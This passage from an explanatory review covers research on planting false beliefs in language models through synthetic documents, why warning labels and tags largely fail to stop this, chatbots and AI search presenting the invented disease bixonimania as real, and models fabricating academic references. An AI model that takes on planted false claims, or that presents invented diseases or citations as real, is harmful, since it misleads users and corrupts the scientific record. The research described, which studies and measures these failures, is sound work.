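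This result doesn't cover untrustworthy sources, because the experiment compared credible sources only with unknown ones. The experiment also used one kind of source at a time, and the sources never disagreed, so learning which ones to trust would not have helped the model.

The warnings were a harsher test. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues describe adding explicit signs of falsehood to every document:

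| Added to the training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| One line stating that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| The same line, plus a summary of the false story and the parts that are wrong | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| A warning in synthetic chats, before the user's question or the assistant's answer | No change | Weaker belief |
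| An instruction to pretend that the story is true, in documents | Weaker belief on a demanding test | No belief |
| The same instruction, in synthetic chats | No belief | No belief |

They also tried a more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". It didn't weaken the model's belief in the plausible claims either. When the team asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it pointed to the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. But it didn't apply the disclaimer when learning from them, or applied it too weakly to matter.

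The original model rated documents on most topics as highly synthetic even when they carried no warning, often nearly as synthetic as those that did. It still learned their claims when trained on them. After training, the models rated documents on their training topic as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model that has absorbed a false claim may therefore be a poor judge of the documents it learned the claim from.

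Only the instruction to pretend reliably kept the model from adopting the claims, and only in chats. Slocum and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown directly, that the model learned the claims as part of a role, which it dropped once the instruction was gone. Either way, "pretend this is true" would be out of place on a web page, and an "unverified" label isn't an instruction to pretend.

Belief in the egregious claims was weaker even without warnings. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The best predictor of whether training instilled a belief was the probability the original model had given to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, which explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Training would probably instill the claim about drug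 A easily, since it contradicts nothing a model has already learned.

### What separates the two sets of results

The experiments differ most obviously in whether the label predicts anything. In those by Berglund and colleagues and by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the text contained two labels and independent evidence about which one to trust. The 40,000 documents about cakes all carried the same warning, and no other documents gave the correct temperature. By the reasoning above, the warning could not help the model predict the false claim, because the claim always followed it.

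A detail of the training method supports this explanation. Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless tag in front of every synthetic document but not in front of the ordinary web pages, so the tag predicted that a document about the planted topic would follow. The model learned this and became much less likely to bring up the topic unprompted, but it still believed the claim. When the team removed the untagged web pages, the model brought up the topic more often again. This fits the explanation because the tag predicted only when the claim would appear, not whether it was true.

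Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that the same kind of tag can limit side effects. Training a model on invented documents can make it treat unrelated made-up companies and drugs as real. Tagging every document lowered the average probability the model gave to these being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. It also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. So a tag can tie part of what a model learns to a context, but it doesn't neatly separate unwanted effects from wanted ones.

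*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) made the connection between label and claim explicit by training a model on documents that each came after a marked block containing the relevant "facts", with about 200 to 500 documents per fact. The trained model accepted such facts more readily than the original model did when given them in a prompt. But under sustained argument, it gave them up more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

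Repetition is the main rival explanation. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that by 10,000 it was already high for the more plausible claims on two of their tests. Suppose a warning reduced each document's effect by three quarters. If the effects simply add up, 40,000 documents with the warning would have the same effect as 10,000 without it, and belief would still be high. The warning would seem to do nothing despite greatly weakening each document's effect. Belief in egregious claims kept rising beyond 10,000 documents, so the same reduction would be visible for those claims, which is the pattern the team found. Few claims on the web appear in thousands of documents that all carry a warning, so labels could work better in practice than these experiments suggest.

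Neither plausibility alone nor model size explains the difference. The aliases in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues were arbitrary, so nothing the model knew made "xyz is Cleopatra" implausible, yet the tags still had an effect. They first noticed this effect at about one billion parameters, and it grew in larger models. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that belief in the claims stayed level or grew stronger with size. Larger models seem to be better at learning both from labels and from false claims.

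For now, a corpus builder who wants to keep a refuted claim out of a model should remove the documents that assert it rather than rely on a warning. Adding documents that explain the refutation would also help, because the model could learn something true from them and the warning would help it predict their content.

### An experiment that would decide between them

An experiment could separate the effect of prediction from that of repetition by varying them independently. A team would invent several thousand plausible claims and write documents about them, each beginning with "verified" or "unverified". In one corpus, separate unlabelled documents would confirm 95% of the verified claims and contradict 95% of the unverified ones. A second corpus would contain the same documents with the labels shuffled, so that they no longer predicted which claims were confirmed.

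After training one model on each corpus, the team would introduce new claims, with both labels, that no other documents discuss. Some claims would appear in one document, some in 100 and some in 10,000. The team would then ask each model about the claims without showing the labels and measure the probability the model gave to them.

If labels matter only when they help the model predict, only the model trained on the informative labels should give verified claims a higher probability, and it should do so even at 10,000 documents. If repetition outweighs the label, the gap between verified and unverified claims should appear when there are few documents and shrink towards zero as the number grows. A third model, with no earlier training on the labels, would show how much the ordinary meaning of "unverified" contributes by itself.

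The team should run this on a model that has only been through pretraining, because fine-tuning a finished chatbot may distort the results. Nutter and colleagues measured the gap between the probability a model assigned to real things existing and the probability it assigned to made-up things existing. For Qwen3-14B, this gap was 87 points before any training on synthetic documents. Training the finished chatbot on them cut it to 31 points. When they instead trained the pretrained version and added the resulting changes to the chatbot, the gap was 70 points, and the chatbot believed in the invented things from the documents just as strongly.

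## How chatbots and AI search repeat labelled claims

A chatbot that can search the web can repeat a refuted claim even if the claim was left out of its training corpus. The search results reach the model along with the user's question, and they may or may not include the claim's label.

### What reaches the model

Most AI search works by retrieval. Software cuts web pages into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index for the few passages that match it best and copies them into the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from that prompt, usually with links to the pages. Some systems use a search engine's snippets instead of their own passages, and some let the model open a whole page.

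A label on a page reaches the model only if it is inside the text copied from that page. *Refiner* (2024), which describes a way to condense retrieved text, includes examples of these copied passages, each with a page title and a block of text. One, from an article about the artist Pedro Reyes, starts partway through the article and stops mid-sentence. It gives no author or date, and it would also lack any warning from the top of the page.

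Ranking passages by their similarity to a question probably makes labels more likely to be lost. A passage that asserts a claim shares many words with a question about it, but a notice such as "not peer-reviewed" shares almost none, so the system will tend to retrieve the claim without the notice.

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), a preprint reporting an invented study of an invented disease, puts its warnings far from its claims. The abstract describes bixonimania as a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about 1 in 90,000 people. The first hint that this is false, a mention of "fictional individuals", comes after about 500 words, and the statement "this entire paper is made up" comes roughly 900 words in, in the results section. A search snippet of the abstract's first 585 characters, the median snippet length for one model in Singha Roy and colleagues'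 tests, would include the 1 in 90,000 figure but no warning.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania to show how text from the web ends up in language models. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she created a fake university and a fake researcher because she expected models to give weight to both. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

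The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Its abstract omits this but reports results for "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z". The Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI, so a dermatologist who read only the abstract could have noticed that something was wrong.

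Chatbots soon described bixonimania as a real disease. The first known example was on 13 April 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" (Kumar 2026, *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*). On the same day, Google's Gemini blamed it on "excessive exposure to blue light", according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*. Perplexity, an AI search engine, said it affected one person in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

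Copilot and Gemini gave the first two answers before either preprint was online. The team submitted the first preprint on 15 April, but the server didn't post it until 26 April, and the second followed on 6 May. Copilot and Gemini must therefore have found the disease somewhere else, most likely in the blog posts from March, so their answers don't fit the frequent retelling that chatbots ignored a plain warning. Perplexity's figure matches the first preprint's abstract, but it could also have come from the blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

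Osmanovic Thunström attributes the answers mainly to training data, although she also mentions that chatbots take information from the web in real time. Live search seems the better explanation for Copilot and Perplexity, because both search the web and a few weeks is very little time to train and release a model. When she described only symptoms, conjunctivitis and allergies came up first. Bixonimania came up after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens.

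### The journal citation and the corrections

On 27 November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). Its discussion includes the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", which cites the second preprint but omits all of its labels. A reader would reasonably give the claim the standing of a peer-reviewed article, so this is a clear status upgrade. It isn't known how the reference got there. A chatbot may have suggested it, or the researchers may have found it themselves and not read it closely.

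The statement stood for 16 months, until *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026 after a *Nature* reporter asked about it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" and records that the authors disagree with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

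The chatbots' answers changed over time. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* in March 2026 as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then described it as real a few days later. *Nature* published its article on 7 April. Kumar reports that by 20 April many commercial chatbots were calling the disease fictional.

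Google said that Gemini's early answers came from a previous model, and OpenAI said that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. Both may be true, but after 7 April a search for "bixonimania" would also have returned news stories about a hoax, so a system could have started giving correct answers without getting better at judging sources. A fairer test of today's chatbots would use a newly invented disease that no journalist has exposed.

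The case proves that a handful of web pages can be enough to get a false medical claim into several major chatbots. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody put a fixed set of questions to each system many times. It also can't show whether the words "made up" had any effect, because there was no matching preprint without them and no public record of which passages each system fetched. Researchers could settle both points by putting two versions of a preprint into a private search index and logging what the system retrieves, which would also avoid publishing false medical claims on the open web.

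### When the label is in the prompt

Even when a source label reaches the model, it may have little effect on the answer. In Jhang's hearsay experiment, adding "someone said that" to new information reduced its effect only modestly in 13 of 15 set-ups. In the other two, the difference was too small to be sure of, and in one of them the hearsay version moved the probability slightly more. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move a belief, so the study can't show whether the reduction is too small.

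Labels that name a type of source can have a clearer effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer. A positive SP means that naming the sources helped the first table. All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available", and 11 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users.

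Repetition overturned this order. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's claim against a social media claim and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in SP, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

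With either kind of repeated table, every model ended up favouring the social media claim. A second user made little difference unless the text appeared twice, so the models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to how many people agreed. This matters for retrieval because popular claims appear on many pages. A search that returned all four of the Gothenburg team's pages would have put four passages about bixonimania from the same people into the prompt.

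Based on the third presentation, a partial remedy may be to merge passages that make the same claim into one and list their sources. Schuster and colleagues caution that removing duplicates is harder in real retrieval systems than in their tables. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model and adding an instruction about credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repetition in the comparison between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2.

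Results are much worse when the label is the name of a real news site. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a certain site gave a different or matching figure, from a third of the true value to three times it, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their professional reliability ratings.

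A site's reliability had almost no relationship with how far a model's answer moved. The rank correlation between them was only 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. In comparisons that held the question and the claimed figure constant, the more reliable site produced the larger change 51 to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The correlation for popularity was about twice that for reliability, 0.07 against 0.03, but both are tiny. Two of the models did no better when the prompt stated that a web search had verified the attribution, or when it presented the claim as a retrieved snippet.

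The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the model has to know about the source. "Civil Registry" identifies the type of source, whereas a news site's name helps only a model that has learned something about the site. The facts in the first study were also invented, so the models had not learned a competing answer. If this explanation is right, a label that spells out a claim's status should work better than a bare web address, but neither study tested labels such as "unverified" or "retracted".

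Models also fail to use information they have about sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with professional ratings. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the professional ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe a similar case, in which a model wrote that a Reuters document was more trustworthy than one from an unknown source but didn't use this when answering. Asking for a rating first still raised the correlation between answer changes and professional ratings from 0.03 with the plain prompt to 0.09. It also takes few extra resources, so developers of search tools may as well do it.

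Newer models in the study did get better at telling accurate figures from inaccurate ones. When given a wrong figure, GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was also the best of the 13 models at shifting its answer further when the claimed figure was closer to the truth than its own. But its sensitivity to reliability was about the same as GPT-3.5's. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models may do better, but this kind of progress relies on the model already knowing something about the subject, so it offers less protection against a claim about a disease that nobody had heard of a month earlier.

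### Retracted papers

A retraction is a validation label added after publication, often after copies of the paper have spread. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three downloadable models could identify 161 high-profile retractions without web access. Given titles and abstracts, GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it often gave the wrong reason, sometimes in detail.

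The models rarely made false claims of retraction. Among 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, Thelwall counted 28 such claims when the models saw titles and abstracts, and 55 when they saw full texts. An answer of "retracted" is therefore worth following up, but "not retracted" is close to useless. If journals had retracted one paper in 500, about one in 610 of the papers that GPT OSS 120B labels "not retracted" would still be retracted. That answer is probably worth even less for obscure papers, because a model's training data is more likely to mention a famous retraction.

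A chatbot with web access can learn of a retraction that came after its training, but only if it runs a search and finds the notice. The *Cureus* retraction is a separate document with its own identifier, so a search could return the sentence about bixonimania without it. The preprint server used a safer method for the second fake study. On 10 April 2026, it replaced the text with a notice, *Withdrawn*, which gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. A system that fetches that page now gets the label without the claim, although copies elsewhere are unaffected. Readers can no longer see the original text there either, which would be a serious drawback for a real paper with one bad reference.

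### Machine-written pages in AI search

A chatbot's citation normally identifies a page, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. A retrieval system could easily lose that information even when a publisher provides it. NDTV's article on bixonimania, for example, opens with three bullet points summarising the story, followed by the question "Did our AI summary help?" A system that copied the bullets without the question would pass on machine-written text under a news organisation's name.

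Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of substantial web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited, which gives a rough idea of how often this might matter. If a system cited five substantial pages at random, the chance that at least one contained AI text would be about 75% (1 − 0.76⁵). At the 6% rate they found for .gov and .edu sites, it would be about 27%. Search engines don't choose pages at random, so the actual chances may differ.

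To replace these estimates with a count, an auditor would have to collect the cited pages and run a detector on them, but some systems make the pages difficult to collect. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of six models over 14 days, found that Gemini's citations were redirect links that a program couldn't trace to the underlying pages. It also found that when asked about Russian news, the models cited English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* for 5.4% of their references combined, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the Russian-language outlet they cited most. English coverage may give different figures or attributions from the local report, so a qualification can disappear before the chatbot fetches anything.

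## Fabricated references and the scientific record

A fabricated reference, also known as a ghost or phantom reference, cites a work that doesn't exist. The preprint that *Cureus* cited for bixonimania doesn't fit this definition, because the preprint existed even though the study it described was fake.

References are provenance labels because they give readers the source of a claim. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for a source for "drug A reduces B" and gets a plausible title, four authors, a journal and a year, all of them invented. The researcher leaves the reference in a draft, a preprint server posts the draft, and a journal publishes it. Google Scholar then lists the invented paper because a published article cites it, and a second researcher finds the listing and cites the paper too. The false label has survived every handoff and looks more credible than when it started. Researchers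 have measured this chain fairly well up to the listing, but they have much less evidence on how often a second author copies an invented reference.

### How often models invent references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. They searched for each title the models gave in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of the four. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

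Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. The small model Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references and never produced one the team could verify.

Models also make mistakes when they cite real papers. In 30.9% of responses, the model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, such as a DOI, the permanent code publishers assign to articles. But only 51.7% of these references had the right authors. Typically, the model got the first author right and made up the others. Most audits of published papers check only titles, so they would miss these errors.

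These rates apply to models working from memory, but many chatbots now search the web. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a safer design for academic search tools. The model cites each retrieved passage by a code, and ordinary software checks the code and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it can't invent one, though it can still misrepresent the paper's findings.

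### From the draft to the journal

An invented reference gets into a manuscript only if the manuscript's authors don't check it. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% of 94 surveyed researchers paste ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 17.3% cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Reviewers offer little protection, since 23 of the 30 surveyed don't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The survey is small, and the real shares could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit bad habits.

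*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest audits so far. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

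Some real references always fail such a search because their formatting is unusual or the databases don't cover their journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't count every failure as an invention. The share of failures was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the normal error rate and estimated the excess with a regression. In simplified form, the estimate for a month is

F = N × (u − u₀)

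where N is the number of references, u is the share without a match and u₀ is the share before chatbots. If a server's papers contain a million references and the unmatched share has risen from 0.5% to 0.9%, about 4,000 are probably inventions. The method can't identify which 4,000 of the 9,000 unmatched references they are.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932. That number is less exact than it looks, because the data stop in August and the team assumed that the trend continued for the last four months. PubMed Central also accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, and the team scaled that part up from a tenth of the archive's recent papers.

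Language models are the most likely main cause of the excess. It is larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds between individual papers. The excess could in principle have another cause, such as a shift towards citing works that databases don't cover.

Fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Readers can't avoid the problem by skipping obviously bad papers. Recognizing a researcher's name doesn't help them spot a fabricated reference either. When such a reference credits a real researcher, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references, so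 the reference gains credibility from a prominent name.

Zhao and colleagues also measured two of the handoffs. Using 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, they estimated that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they probably stopped most of the rest by rejecting manuscripts for other faults. The team then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Some may be real but obscure works that nobody had reason to remove, so the rate for invented references could be lower.

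If both rates applied to the same chain, about 67% of invented references would survive moderation and journal review (0.788 × 0.853), but this is only a rough guide because the rates come from different servers. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, with no consistent trend in between, so a journal's prestige offers limited reassurance. Even editors can miss invented references in their own work. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* quotes two scholars who confirmed that they hadn't written papers the editorial attributed to them.

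### Why the counts differ

Topaz's group published a separate audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, it found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* swaps two digits and gives 4,406.) One paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026.

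Other audits report much higher rates. Veerbeek (2026), in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, examined publications from Dutch universities. Xu and colleagues audited eight conferences on AI and computer security. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers three conferences on language technology, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises its yearly rates. GPTZero, which sells detection software, audited the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that is also one of Xu and colleagues' eight. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited the same edition in *Phantom References*.

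| Audit | What it counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's group, *The Lancet* | Non-existent titles, only in references with an identifier | 0.04% in 2023, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Veerbeek | Works that staff couldn't trace by hand, only in articles with at least two suspect references | 0.18% since 2023, 0.5% most recently |
| GPTZero | Confirmed inventions at NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
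| Xu and colleagues | Wrong or untraceable titles, checked by hand | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Invented references | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Non-existent works and largely wrong author lists at NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 5% with at least two |

The *Lancet* audit undercounts fabricated references, mainly because it excluded references without PubMed identifiers. It could therefore catch a fabrication only if the reference came with an identifier, usually one belonging to another paper. The audit verified 97.1 million of 126 million references. *Practical Neurology* notes the exclusion and adds that the audit never estimated how many fabrications it missed.

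Zhao and colleagues covered the same archive as the *Lancet* audit. Papers in their PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 at the end of that year, about 27 times fewer. Veerbeek's hand-checked articles averaged 3.6 invented references each, which implies about 180 per 10,000 articles at the latest rate of one affected article in 200. The true number for biomedicine probably lies between the two archive-wide figures, but the evidence can't narrow that range much.

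Different definitions explain much of the gap between the NeurIPS counts. Russinovich and colleagues count a real title with a largely wrong author list as a fabrication, and models make this error in about half of their verifiable references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference with the right title and venue but entirely wrong authors. Most title searches would pass that reference as valid. GPTZero's count is also partial, because it found hundreds of suspected cases but lists only 100 confirmed ones.

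Checking references by hand lowers the counts considerably. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspect references and confirmed 30. Fewer than one in ten of the suspect references that Veerbeek's team examined by hand were invented. The others were mostly old works, translations, book chapters behind paywalls and papers with small errors in their titles. After 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references, Xu and colleagues confirmed 29% as invalid. An automatic flag therefore justifies checking a reference but doesn't prove that somebody invented it.

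Despite these differences, the audits that cover several years all show a steep rise in fabricated references in 2024 or 2025, so the trend is more certain than the level.

### Whether invented works collect citations

Google Scholar can show invented papers in its search results, complete with citation counts. When a reference matches none of its documents, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. These entries are useful for print-only books and other real works that it can't read. Tay notes that the databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create them. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, warns that many researchers take a listing in Google Scholar as proof that a paper exists.

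Zhao and colleagues found that references to untraceable works with entries of this kind have increased steeply since 2024. Their main estimate excludes most of these references because they treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A fabricated reference that enough papers copy is therefore not counted as fabricated.

The best-documented case is "Education governance and datafication", a paper attributed to Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, who never wrote it. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) reproduces Williamson's account of finding it cited in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. A web search then turned up the same title with a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different journal. By the time Tay checked, Google Scholar showed 43 citations.

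Models may have generated some of those 43 citations independently, without anyone copying them from another paper. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study that found hallucinated citations to be predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The study examined 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. Copied references would mostly match, so the low share of duplicates suggests that models generated many of the citations separately. The duplicates could also have arisen without copying, because a model can produce the same likely combination twice.

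The test of 26 models also suggests that models rarely repeat a specific fabricated reference from memory. Fifty of the 69 passages in the test had been published with a fabricated reference, but the titles the models gave for those passages were mostly unlike the published ones. Title similarity averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

Models that search the web can spread a fabricated reference more directly. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the Williamson paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes, but not always, found a post exposing the paper as fake.

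Other evidence does not include a rate. Dataconomy reports that Andrew Heiss of Georgia State University found dozens of published articles citing variants of non-existent studies. Topaz told Columbia Nursing, in *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, that other papers already cite some of the invented works and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to guide treatment. Topaz gave no count, but someone could produce one by searching later papers for the 4,046 fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit. Matching the invented authors, page numbers and identifiers as well as the titles would help separate copied references from newly fabricated ones.

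### Copied references before chatbots

Researchers were citing non-existent papers long before language models could generate fake references. The publisher Elsevier once made up a reference, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two co-authors, to illustrate its formatting rules. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found nearly 400 articles in Web of Science that cited it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reported that the count had passed 500, and Rutgers University (2020) recorded 1,180 citations on Google Scholar as of November 2020.

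Most of those authors probably never believed the paper existed. Nearly 90% of the citations in the 2017 count were in conference proceedings, probably because authors forgot to delete the sample references from a template. But Rutgers also describes a later study in which several papers seemed to have copied the reference from earlier ones. So a large citation count can build up with little deliberate copying, and copying can then add to it.

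Physicists Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) used misprints to estimate how often people copy references. One famous physics paper had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. People working from the original would seldom make the same typing error independently, so most of the 196 were apparently copied from someone else's reference. From the ratio of 45 to 196, or 23%, they estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors read the original. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a person can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere.

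Copying software output can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited AugMix, a real paper on image recognition, under the wrong title. They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. All 16 papers' authors may have trusted a tool they had good reason to think reliable.

Older habits therefore explain part of the recent counts. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024 and 1.61% in 2025. If the old rate had continued, it would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. The *Lancet* audit found a far lower starting rate, so older errors can explain only a small part of its rise.

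### How citation turns a hypothesis into a fact

A claim can also gain standing through references that are all real. The neurologist Steven Greenberg documented this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (*BMJ*, 2009), which examines the belief that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg mapped the citations among papers that addressed the belief. The network had 242 papers, 675 citations and 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief.

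Three things gave the belief more authority than its evidence supported:

- Authors cited the studies that supported the belief and largely ignored those that weakened it. Greenberg calls this citation bias.
- Reviews and other papers without any relevant data repeated the belief, which he calls amplification. If five reviews cite one experiment and ten later papers each cite all five reviews, there are 50 paths leading back to the same experiment.
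- Some papers changed what the cited work had established, which he calls invention. One form of it turned a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone.

The last of these is a certainty distortion with a citation attached. If one paper proposes that "drug A may reduce B" and the next cites it for "drug A reduces B", the second claim appears to have a source. A third author who cites the second paper would have to read the first to find the "may". Greenberg found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, so the overstated belief had also helped to justify requests for money.

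The study covers one disputed belief and depends on Greenberg's reading of each citation, so it can't show how common such distortions are. Other fields have their own examples. *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) describes how careless referencing led to the common belief that most academic articles never get cited.

Every paper cited in a network like Greenberg's exists, so a search for missing titles would find nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. So although hallucinated references are a useful measure of how little people check, they may be the smaller part of the damage.

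### Retraction notices that citing authors leave out

A retraction is about as strong as a validation label gets, since the journal withdraws its support for the paper and publishes a notice. Researchers have also studied retractions for much longer than AI labels. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) covered 7,813 retracted papers indexed in PubMed and 13,252 passages that cited them after retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Citing authors described the papers in much the same way before and after the notice appeared.

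Some of these authors had probably submitted their manuscripts before the retraction, which would make the omission less careless. But that can't explain omissions that continue for years. Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations to a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Eleven years after the retraction, 107 of the 112 later citations they could examine in context didn't mention it.

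The 5.4% excludes everyone who saw the notice and decided not to cite the paper, so it is not a survival rate for all retraction labels. But a reader of one of the other passages gets the claim without its label, and has to look up the cited paper to learn of the retraction. Someone working from a PDF saved years earlier wouldn't see the notice even then.

Most papers with invented references carry no notice that citing works could repeat. When Topaz's group completed its *Lancet* audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. A reader who followed a citation to one of those papers on the journal's own site would find no warning.

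### How often authors disclose AI use

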